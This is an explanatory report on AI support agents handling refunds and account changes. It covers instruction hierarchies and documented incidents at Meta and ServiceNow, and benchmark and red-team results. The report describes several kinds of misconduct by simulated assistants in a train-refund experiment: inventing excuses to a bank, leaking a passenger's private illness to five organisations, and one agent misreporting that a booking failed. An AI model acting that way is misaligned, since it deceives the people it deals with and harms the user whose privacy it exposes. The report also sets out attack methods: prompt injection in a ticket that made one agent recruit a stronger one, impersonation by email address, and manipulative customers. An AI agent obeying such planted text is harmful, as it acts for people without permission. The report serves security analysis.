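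A value can also become wrong with time. In Siu and colleagues' framework, a source counts as authenticated only while it is logged in, so a user who has logged out no longer counts. A "yes" that the login system correctly stored on Monday doesn't show who is typing on Friday. To use the field safely, the code would need a record of which program wrote it, when, and for which session.

### What training can do

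Training models to follow the ranking of roles more reliably partly addresses these problems. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains its models to follow the order system, developer, user, tool.

Their rule works on sets of possible replies. Let B₀ be the set of every reply the model could give. Each role adds its instructions in turn, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from role i. If any of the replies still allowed also satisfy the new instructions, the model keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none do, the model ignores the new instructions, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. A lower-ranked instruction can therefore rule out more replies, but it can't allow one that a higher-ranked instruction has ruled out.

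To train this, the researchers wrote simple high-priority instructions, such as to keep a PIN secret or answer in a particular format. A second model then wrote lower-priority messages meant to make the model being trained break those instructions. It could test each message and revise it. A short program checked whether the trained model's reply still obeyed the higher-priority instruction, and the trained model learned from the result.

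This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one in eight of those attacks still worked. The model also improved on attacks it had not seen in training, including fake system messages. The drawbacks were modest, though users' preference for its replies fell slightly.

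Other work suggests that this ability varies a lot between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some followed the system message, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came from. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) reports that the same training raised scores on tasks with conflicting instructions to 70.7 for a Qwen model but only to 15.2 for a Llama model. Explaining the ranking in the prompt instead helped little on an earlier benchmark, IHEval, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

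Real systems may also need more levels of priority than models have learned. A shop might want to distinguish its managers, staff, triage agent and customers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, each marked explicitly in the prompt. Even the best models got fewer than half of the tasks right. One missed instruction failed the whole task, but the conflicts were plain and nobody was trying to trick the model. The researchers also assumed that the software had already given every instruction the correct level, and several of the routes above break that assumption.

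### Why ranking instructions doesn't show what is true

Even perfect ranking of instructions wouldn't settle whether the customer's claim is true, because the claim isn't an instruction. Suppose the developers tell the refund agent never to refund more than the order price. A well-trained agent will refuse a request for $300 because it conflicts with that rule. Now suppose the developers allow a larger refund if an agent has approved it. The request then conflicts with the rule only if no agent approved the $300, so the refund agent has to decide whether the approval exists before it can tell whether there is a conflict. If it believes the customer, it can pay the $300 and, as far as the ranking is concerned, obey both her and the developers.

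The identity check has the same gap. Training can make the account agent more reliably follow the instruction "Change the email only for a verified customer", but whether this customer is verified is a question of fact that the ranking doesn't settle.

Guo and colleagues' training method doesn't cover this kind of case. Their programs had to check a reply against only the higher-priority instruction, whatever the lower-priority message contained. That works for a secret PIN, but it can't work for an exception that is valid only if someone at the shop approved a refund last week, because neither the instruction nor the reply contains that information.

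A rule with no exceptions would avoid the problem for the $300, but it would also stop the model from judging when to make an exception, which is what makes a model useful for refunds. Such a rule wouldn't help with the email address, since the shop must sometimes let a real owner change it.

Even if a model ranked instructions perfectly, each route would leave it without some piece of information:

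| Route | Whether the role label is right | What the model would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript as one stream | Yes | Whether the customer's statement is true |
| The triage agent's summary | Yes, a model wrote it | Which parts came from the customer |
| Text that software moves to a higher role | No | Where the text first came from |
| A history from the customer's device | Possibly not | Whether the earlier messages are genuine |
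| A stored "yes" | A field has no role | Which program set it, and when |

A handoff record that labels the source of each item could supply some of this. But a correct label on the customer's sentence would only show that she wrote it. To find out whether anyone approved $300, the shop's software would have to check a record of approvals that neither she nor the triage agent's model can write to. None of the three agents in the example has a tool that reads such a record, so the refund agent can't find out by reasoning more carefully about the conversation.

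## What has gone wrong in real support systems?

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to send password reset links to email addresses that had never belonged to those accounts. The shop's customer makes a similar request when she asks for a new email address on her account. Two other cases involve ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to run their help desks. A security researcher made support agents in that software act for someone who lacked permission, but no victims are known.

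### Meta's High Touch Support

Meta promised in December 2025 that a new AI assistant would make it "faster and simpler" for people to get back into locked accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The company launched the assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram in March (Meta, 2026). Meta advertises on its product page, *Customer support*, that the assistant can act for users, for instance by resetting their passwords, whereas older help centres only pointed them to articles.

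Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, is the fullest official account of what went wrong. It concerns a tool called High Touch Support, which press reports identify as the assistant. The tool helps people locked out of Instagram, who can ask it to send a password reset link to their email address.

People who need an account recovery tool can't log in, so the tool has to determine without a password whether they own the account. The email address on file is one of the few other things it can check.

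High Touch Support sent the link to the address the person typed, even if the account had never had that address. The system should have compared the typed address with the one in the account's records and rejected such requests. Ordinary code can make that comparison without judging whether anyone is honest.

Engadget reports that the assistant apparently relied instead on the user's location, which an attacker can fake and many people besides the owner share.

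In the letter, Meta writes that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". This probably means the chat tool was supposed to pass on an address the user gave, and other software was supposed to refuse a wrong one. If so, the attackers didn't have to get the model to break its instructions, because it was meant to arrange reset links.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection, which is a poor fit for Meta's description of what happened. The article also reports a comparison to the confused deputy problem, which fits better because the attackers had no right to reset a stranger's password.

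Meta has an obvious interest in separating its AI product from the fault, and the letter gives no technical detail that would let an outsider verify the distinction. But The Decoder, drawing on a security blog called The CyberSec Guru, roughly agrees that the check was missing from the software the model could call.

### How much harm the Instagram attacks did

In the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reports 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them in Maine. The figure is an upper bound. Meta counted users who met all of these conditions:

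- Someone had reset their password through the tool.
- They had not turned on two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
- An unauthorised person had probably entered the account.

SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* wrongly presents the figure as a minimum, "at least 20,225", and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* makes the same mistake. However, Meta didn't count people whose passwords were reset by an attacker if two-factor login then kept the attacker out.

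An intruder could have read private messages, dates of birth, phone numbers and other details in the accounts. Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what personal information, if any, anyone had accessed.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers claimed these had a resale value of more than $500,000, while The Decoder cites reports that two of them were together worth over $1 million. Neither figure comes from a confirmed sale.

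In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, users whose accounts had been stolen said they had no way to take the problem to a human. Their main way to complain was the same support channel the attacker had used to get in.

According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on May 31, the day it says it discovered the attacks, and cancelled all outstanding reset links that had come through the faulty path. It also forced every account that might be affected through a security check and told the users to reset their passwords. Meta says that before it relaunches the tool, it will fix the address comparison at the start of Instagram's recovery process so that the comparison happens before any reset. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Meta proposes no change to the model in the letter.

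The Decoder reports that Meta objected to the term "data breach" because nobody had broken into its systems. That may be accurate, but attackers don't need to break in if they can get a reset link by asking for one.

### Where the press and Meta's letter disagree

The most important disagreement is about whether two-factor login stopped the attackers. Meta says an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account's owner had not turned on two-factor login. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed it entirely, and Engadget also reports takeovers of accounts that had it.

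Meta's letter is more likely to be right than the other reports. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published a video of the method said it had failed against accounts with two-factor login. They made that statement before Meta wrote its letter, and they had no reason to play down their own attack. If the other reports were correct, however, Meta's figure of 20,225 would not be an upper bound, because it excludes accounts with two-factor login.

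Descriptions of the method also differ. The letter describes a reset link sent to an address that had never been on the account. In press reports, the assistant first linked the new address to the account, then sent a code to that address, and the reset followed. The press version is closer to the shop's `change_email` tool. In both versions, the requester supplied the address that was then used to prove that the account was hers.

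Accounts of the timing conflict. The Decoder reports that the wave of high-profile takeovers began on May 29 and that Meta disabled the vulnerable functions that evening, but Meta says it discovered the problem two days later. The Decoder also cites The CyberSec Guru's finding that the method first appeared on Telegram in late March. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that users were still losing accounts after Meta had announced a fix.

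| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | First mention of the method on Telegram | The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru |
| April 17 | The breach begins | Maine Attorney General |
| May 29 | Prominent takeovers begin, and Meta makes an emergency fix that evening | The Decoder |
| May 31 | Meta discovers the attacks and disables the tool | Meta |
| June 1 | Meta's spokesman says the issue is resolved | Engadget |
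| June 2 | More users report losing their accounts | The Next Web, citing TechCrunch |
| June 19 | Date listed for notifying the affected users | Maine Attorney General |

Krebs on Security describes instructions spreading on Telegram on May 31, which would be odd if the method had stopped working on May 29. Meta could also have made a partial fix on May 29 and a full one on May 31, but its letter gives only the May 31 date. The late-March posts don't necessarily conflict with the April 17 date, since people may have discussed the method before anyone used it successfully, or before the earliest case Meta could trace.

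The reports from June 2 may come from people who had only just noticed an earlier takeover. They may also involve another method, because The CyberSec Guru described one that used Facebook's recovery process, which Meta had apparently not yet fixed. According to Meta's dates, the attacks went on for 44 days before the company discovered them.

Neither the letter nor the press coverage shows whether High Touch Support was one agent or several. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when a powerful tool acts on what a user types without verifying it, but it can't show that a handoff made the problem worse.

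### Now Assist: a ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow's Now Assist adds AI agents to the software that companies use to handle support tickets. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security products for such platforms, published an attack devised by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research. In his test, the attacker had permission to do little more than open a ticket.

Now Assist agents can find and use one another even if no developer has put them in the same workflow. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery, and it depends on three conditions, all of which held by default:

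- The language model supports discovery. Both of the models that customers could choose at the time did so.
- The agents belong to the same team. When a company deploys agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow groups them into a team automatically, often without anyone at the company realising.
- The agents are marked as discoverable. ServiceNow does this when someone publishes an agent.

The AiA ReAct Engine, a background program, then passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, it calls a second background program, the Orchestrator, which searches the team for the most suitable one. This is closer to a manager calling a helper than to a handoff. But a weak agent can still bring in a stronger one because of something it has read, much as the shop's triage agent can bring in the refund agent.

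Costello's test used two ready-made ServiceNow agents, which he put in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets so they could be put in the right category. The other could read, create and update records, including tickets. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As this user, Costello opened a ticket and put instructions for AI agents in its description. The administrator then asked the first agent to handle the ticket. The agent followed the instructions and used the second agent to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

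The first agent treated the description as part of its task, although the administrator who had started the task hadn't written it. Both agents also had the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. ServiceNow's access controls had correctly stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket, but they didn't stop the agents, which were acting for someone who was allowed to open it. Nothing checked who had written the instruction or whether that person could have carried it out himself.

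It often makes sense to run an agent with its user's permissions rather than broad powers of its own. The refund agent would be safer if it could do only what the customer in the chat was entitled to do. That arrangement fails when one person starts the task and another writes the text that steers it. For example, if a supervisor at the shop asked an agent to clear a backlog of customer messages, a customer's message could steer an agent that has the supervisor's permissions.

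AppOmni reports no real victims. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of the system. He concludes that the damage depends on which tools the team's agents have.

### Why ServiceNow called it intended, and what supervision can do

ServiceNow's security team confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation to make this clearer. AppOmni doesn't give the team's reasons, but the team's position has some logic. Discovery is meant to let one agent enlist another for a job it can't do alone, and the agents had the permissions of the person who started them. Customers could change every setting involved, and Costello agrees that configuration made the attack possible.

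The weakness of this defence is that a company could end up with agents that recruit one another because it never changed the default settings. Costello writes that even most administrators don't realise the two background programs exist. Those administrators can hardly have decided to accept the risk the programs create.

At least one condition, though, was not an overlooked default. According to Costello, these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously. ServiceNow also offers supervised execution, in which the agent shows the user each action and waits for approval. Costello advises companies to use it for any tool that can change records or send email. In his test, the administrator had asked for a ticket to be categorised, so a request to approve copying text from a different ticket would at least have given her a chance to notice that something was wrong.

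In ServiceNow's Now Assist, developers set supervision for each tool, but another setting can override it. If a company turns on `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. Suppose the shop used Now Assist, and its refund agent had an autonomous order lookup and an `issue_refund` tool that needed approval. With the override on, the agent would issue refunds without approval because the lookup is autonomous. ServiceNow leaves the override off by default.

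Costello's other main recommendation is to split agents into teams that each contain only those needed for one kind of task. The agent that reads tickets could still be tricked by the instructions, but it would have no stronger agent to recruit. He acknowledges that this limits the damage without removing the risk. He also recommends continuous monitoring, which AppOmni sells a product for, whereas his advice on supervision and teams uses settings that ServiceNow's customers already have.

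### BodySnatcher: an email address in place of a login

Supervised execution relies on the system correctly identifying the person who approves an action. In January 2026, AppOmni published BodySnatcher, a second finding by Costello, in which that identification failed.

The weakness was in the connection between outside programs and ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent. Companies use this connection to let employees order equipment or file tickets from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow separately. Virtual Agent originally followed workflows that a developer had defined in advance. ServiceNow later extended the connection so that outside AI agents could send requests to its own AI agents. One of ServiceNow's agents, installed for every customer of the product, could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and their roles.

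A connection of this kind has to establish which program is calling and which person it is calling for. ServiceNow identified the program by a secret that worked like a password, but the secret never changed and was the same for every customer. To identify the person, ServiceNow accepted an email address. Anyone who had the secret could supply an employee's address, and the system would treat the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee.

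The connection did not require any proof that the person was the employee. Many companies require a second factor or a central company login before an employee can use ServiceNow, but this connection bypassed both. The shared secret made things worse because it opened the same route into every customer's system. A different secret for each customer would have reduced the number of possible attackers, but anyone who stole a company's secret could still have impersonated any of its employees.

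Costello considers the impersonation alone a fairly small problem. An attacker could have messaged the support staff in an employee's name, perhaps to trick them into doing something, but couldn't have read their replies. The AI agents made it serious because they could do anything the impersonated employee was allowed to do.

In his demonstration, Costello started without an account and impersonated an administrator. He had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role, then reset the new user's password and logged in.

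Supervised execution was on, and the agent requested confirmation before creating the user and again before assigning the role. Costello, still posing as the administrator, gave both confirmations. He couldn't see the requests, because ServiceNow sent them to an address he didn't control, but it accepted his approval. Supervision might have helped if the requests had gone to the real administrator through a channel Costello couldn't use.

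Costello also found that an attacker could reach an agent the company had never deployed to a chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had permission to run it. A company that had installed the AI product but ignored the ready-made agents could therefore still have been exposed.

ServiceNow let an outside program name the person it represented, and ServiceNow's own agents acted on that identity without checking it again. The shop would make the same mistake if its triage agent passed on an email address that a customer had typed and its account agent accepted it as proof of who she was.

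### ServiceNow's fix

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day, and a week later it fixed the flaw and emailed its customers. It replaced the shared credentials and removed the ready-made agent that could create records in any table. The flaw has the public identifier CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni lists the first versions that contain the fix:

| Application | First fixed versions |
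|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's cloud customers didn't have to do anything, but customers who run the software on their own machines have to install the update themselves.

The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which emphasizes what the agent could do once it was running. Costello gives more weight to the identity check and argues that requiring a second factor during linking would have stopped the attack at its first step. ServiceNow dealt with one weakness in the identity check by changing the credentials, and one in the agent's privileges by removing the agent.

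Costello thinks these fixes address one instance of a wider problem. Companies build their own agents and connections on the platform, and some may again accept an email address as proof of identity or give an agent as much power as the one ServiceNow removed. He advises them to require a second factor for linking accounts, review each agent before it goes into use, and switch off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow has a setting that requires the second factor, but it works only if the script that links the accounts also carries out the check.

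### Confirmed harm and demonstrated weaknesses

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its ranking deserves some caution. Still, an attacker who became an administrator could have reached nearly everything in a company's ServiceNow system. Of the three cases, only Meta's has confirmed victims.

| Case | What the evidence establishes | Confirmed harm | Part played by several agents |
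|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's High Touch Support | Outsiders used the weakness for weeks | Account takeovers, 20,225 people at most by Meta's count | Unknown |
| Now Assist | A researcher showed that it worked | None reported | One agent recruited another |
| BodySnatcher | A researcher showed that it worked from start to finish | None known | An outside program could direct ServiceNow's agents |

Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known use of BodySnatcher by attackers, and the vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". This is reassuring but not conclusive, because ServiceNow would have treated the attacker's actions as the impersonated employee's, and a company checking its records might not have recognised them as an attack. Meta, which has far more resources than most companies, took more than six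 weeks to discover what was happening on Instagram.

The case with real victims therefore provides no evidence about handoffs, and there are no known victims of the one that depended on an agent bringing in another. Now Assist's behaviour also remains possible by design. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher, but for agent discovery it clarified its documentation, so each customer's exposure depends on how it sets up its agent teams and which tools it lets run without approval.

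## How often do agents with refund and account tools break the rules?

The Meta and ServiceNow cases show that a support agent can act for the wrong person, but not how often agents break the rules in ordinary use. Most published numbers come from simulations in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The best known are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024.

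### A test that checks the database

In a τ-bench task, the model playing the customer gets an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail version has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change records, and the airline version has 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

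When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. Suppose the correct outcome for the shop's customer is an $80 refund and no change to her email address. The agent would fail the task if it refunded her $300 or refunded nothing.

Checking the database matters because an agent can be wrong about what it has done. In August 2026, a passenger complained that Delta's AI concierge had cancelled her whole trip after telling her that her flight home remained booked. The refund record she posted listed both flights, according to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*. This is one passenger's account, and nothing in it suggests that she tried to trick the agent. A test that graded only the conversation could have passed the agent. View from the Wing also notes that human airline agents have made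 similar mistakes for years, so an error rate for software means little without one for staff.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A shop needs its agent to handle a request correctly for every customer who makes it. *τ-bench* (2024) therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks.

If an agent succeeds at a task 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. It would therefore fail at least once in about a third of sets of eight attempts.

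To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

The 66% assumes that every task is equally likely to fail, which gives the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent that averages 95%. If the agent always failed the same one task in twenty and always passed the rest, pass^8 would be 95%. That isn't necessarily better for the shop, because anyone who found a request the agent always gets wrong could repeat it.

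A fraudster needs only one success, so the relevant measure for fraud is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the refund agent wrongly paid a particular false claim 5% of the time, someone who made eight independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of getting the money.

### The scores in 2026

Top scores on some of these tests are close to perfect. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' rankings for *Tau2 Telecom*, with 99.3%, and *Tau2 Retail*, with 91.9%. In the Telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide her through fixing her phone. LLM Stats is a score tracker, so these figures are second-hand.

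The airline scores are harder to interpret because 24 of the 50 original tasks had known faults, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel, so an agent could fail by following the rules. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 79.5% for that model on the 26 remaining tasks, each worth almost four percentage points. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark published in October, argues that τ-bench still contains invalid tasks after later revisions and combines its scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are.

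Sierra's newer banking test, described in its *τ³-Bench* announcement, is much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents before it can, for example, open a dispute or issue a credit. At launch, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when testers gave it exactly the documents it needed. Three models were just above 50% on 1 December 2026 in Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

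| Test | Model | Tasks passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | LLM Stats |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | LLM Stats |
| Airline, cleaned | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | Princeton HAL |
| Banking | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Agents complete fewer tasks by voice than by text. In Sierra's voice tests, they completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying. The most common obstacle was authentication. An agent that misheard one letter of a name or an email address couldn't find the customer's account, and every later step failed. These errors keep honest customers from getting into their own accounts.

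### How many failures break a rule?

An agent can fail a τ-bench task without breaking a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists policy violations as one of the ways agents fail, alongside wrong information, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests.

Princeton HAL scores compliance separately from accuracy, on a scale where 1 is best. GPT-5.5 scores 0.936 for compliance, well above its accuracy. Among the 13 agents in its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranking in March 2026, one completed only half the tasks correctly but scored 0.78 for compliance. These agents seem to fail more often by getting something wrong or leaving it undone than by doing what the policy forbids, though their compliance scores varied widely, from 0.67 to 0.99.

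Results also depend on who builds the agent. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding systems a company's records and had them build a support agent, sometimes starting from existing code. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while agents built by an expert passed 82.2%. The expert worked from the true policy, which the coding systems had to piece together, so 82.2% is closer to a ceiling than to an average team's result.

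The AI-built agents often failed because their builders had searched the records by keyword and missed the rules. One also told a customer that a booking hadn't gone through when it had. With a refund, the same honest mistake could lead the customer to request the money again.

### What happens when customers push

The simulated customers in τ-bench have no strategy for getting around the rules. A variant called τ-trait tests how well agents cope with more varied personalities, but it doesn't test how they handle customers who are trying to cheat.

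In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM turned τ-bench into a security test. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The researchers selected 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They also adapted 30 retail tasks by adding an authentication tool and a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

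The study compared two kinds of simulated customer. The ordinary customer asked for the forbidden action without planning to deceive the agent. The strategic customer, controlled by a system called CRAFT, used the company's policy to plan a misleading account of the case. Each customer tried each task four times. GPT-4o played the customer in all the following results.

| Model acting as the agent | Airline, ordinary customer | Airline, strategic customer | Retail, ordinary customer | Retail, strategic customer |
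|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3% | 71.3% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 47.5% | 67.5% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 52.5% or 58.8% (the paper gives both) | 80.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

The first column is perhaps the most worrying. GPT-4o broke the airline's policy in 42.5% of attempts when the customer did little more than ask. Manipulation raised the rate by 27.5 points, to 70%, so customers who used no strategy succeeded more than half as often as those who did. A defence aimed only at customers who lie would miss these plain requests. The percentages cover only requests that the agent should have refused, not airline conversations in general.

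Agents did much better in the retail tasks, where they had one clear rule and a tool for following it. In the airline tasks, the answer often depended on facts such as the fare type or whether the passenger had insurance, and an agent could make a mistake by accepting the customer's word without checking the reservation. An agent could make the same mistake with the shop's customer, who cites an approval by "the previous agent". The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. GPT-4o's 0% with ordinary retail customers comes from 120 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5% even if every attempt were independent.

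Repeated attempts raised the success rates. With four tries at the same airline task, the strategic customer got GPT-4o to break the rules at least once 85% of the time, and Qwen every time. In retail, the rates were 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for Qwen. Knowing the policy also helped the attacker. When Nakash and colleagues removed the part of CRAFT that analysed the policy, success against GPT-4o in the airline tasks fell from 70% to 55%. Shops usually publish their returns policies, so an attacker would often have this advantage.

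The researchers tried three defences, all of which changed only the text the agent read. They told the agent that the policy outranked the customer, repeated the full policy before every reply, or repeated only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best, but after four tries the strategic customer still succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

This study is limited because its models all date from 2024 or early 2025, its attackers had the full policy, and its 20 airline scenarios are a small sample. No comparable test of 2026 models seems to have been published. Newer models may well do better after training on which instructions take priority, but that training doesn't cover false statements of fact, which many of the airline failures depended on.

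*When AI Decides* reports a large field experiment in which an AI agent offered real customers partial refunds without requiring them to return the goods. Refund payouts rose, and some customers showed signs of strategic behaviour, but processing costs fell and customers bought more afterwards, so the policy increased profit overall. A shop could therefore reasonably accept some undeserved small refunds. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to changing the email address on an account, because the person who loses the account doesn't benefit.

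### When an assistant does the pushing

Customers may soon send AI assistants to argue for them. In October 2026, Vals AI published an experiment by an independent AI safety specialist in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a cancelled train from London to Glasgow. The passenger had missed the 28-day deadline by a week. She told the assistants to try everything possible and said she would do nothing herself.

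TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation that covered up to 12 weeks. Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't pass the bank's identity checks on the passenger's behalf, so it falsely claimed that she couldn't complete them because she was abroad, and later because she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about her mother's illness, told five organisations about it and wrongly gave the illness as the reason for the late claim. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in the full 12 weeks.

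None of the assistants got the refund. They sent 152 messages to the simulated bank, which opened no dispute. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) explains that a language model wrote all the replies, so the result doesn't show that a real bank would have done the same. The researchers intercepted every outgoing message, so none reached a real company or person.

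Each assistant ran only once, in one scenario, so the results can't rank the models or show how often any of them would invent an excuse. The test software also prompted the assistants to continue when they stopped, which may have made them more persistent. Gemini recognised that it was in a test after a web form failed, and this may have affected what it did next.

The experiment still makes it harder to separate honest errors from manipulated ones. The passenger's claim was late but genuine, and she hadn't told anyone to lie. If an assistant invented an approval on behalf of the shop's customer, the refund agent would read a false claim that the customer might not know about. Assistants also make it easy to try repeatedly, so pass@k is a more realistic measure of the shop's risk.

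### Whether anyone has tested the handoff itself

We know of no published experiment that isolates the effect of a handoff on wrongful refunds and account changes. Such an experiment would need to keep the customer, policy and tools the same. It could then compare one agent with several, or a receiving agent that gets the full transcript with one that gets filtered context.

The closest study is *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), written for LangChain, which makes software for building agents. It compared three designs on a version of τ-bench with extra, unrelated subject areas: a single agent, a "swarm" whose agents hand conversations to one another, and a supervisor that delegates to specialists. According to a summary on daily.dev, the swarm did best, while the single agent got much worse as more unrelated material was added.

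LangChain improved the supervisor's performance by nearly 50% through several changes, including removing handoff messages from the context and changing how the supervisor passed on replies. The context an agent inherits may therefore affect how well it works, though the other changes could also explain the improvement. Because LangChain measured completed tasks, the result doesn't show whether an agent would be less likely to pay a false claim.

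Other experiments come less close:

- Shi and colleagues found that none of the AI-built agents whose designs they classified used several agents. In a separate telecom trial, a hint to route customers by intent and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%, but the hint combined two changes.
- *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) used several agents to rewrite what the acting agent reads, with the aim of making it more reliable.
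- *AgentArch* (2025) compared 18 designs on business workflows, including single agents and groups of agents.

The delegation attacks on coding agents succeeded in 32% to 100% of attempts. Those tests did vary the role in which text arrived, but they didn't include a customer or a refund tool.

Existing scores therefore can't show whether splitting the shop's support between three agents makes a wrongful refund more or less likely. The refund agent might do better than a single agent because it has fewer rules to follow, or worse because it acts on the triage agent's mistakes. Testing each agent separately and multiplying the success rates wouldn't answer this, since what the triage agent writes changes the refund agent's task.

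A proper test would also need nearly 600 independent conversations for each design to distinguish a 5% rate of wrongful refunds from a 2% rate, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. Each figure in the IBM study comes from only 80 airline attempts.

### What vendors disclose about their own tests

Benchmark scores mostly measure how models behave in a test environment. A company buying a support product would also want to know how that product behaves with its own prompts, tools and safeguards.

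The MIT AI Agent Index records what developers have made public about their agents. Its *AI Agents* entry covers the ServiceNow product line that Costello examined, and lists "None found" under the types of risk evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing and benchmark performance. The entry does list a programme for researchers to report vulnerabilities, and it cites AppOmni's work on agents that recruit one another.

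"None found" means that a customer reading the entry would find no error rate for these agents, either with honest users or with users trying to cheat. She would have to ask ServiceNow for one or measure it herself with the tools and approval settings she plans to use. ServiceNow may still have tested the agents, and one entry can't show what other vendors disclose.

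## What should be passed to the receiving agent, and in what form?

A shop can pass its refund agent the whole conversation, only a case number, or something in between. Passing on more saves customers from repeating themselves, but it also gives dishonest customers more ways to influence the agent.

### Five options for inherited context

There seems to be no published experiment that compares the options, so the comparison below follows from how each one works.

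| What the refund agent gets | What an attacker can still influence | What an honest customer loses | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything she wrote, and anything the triage agent repeated | Nothing | Almost none |
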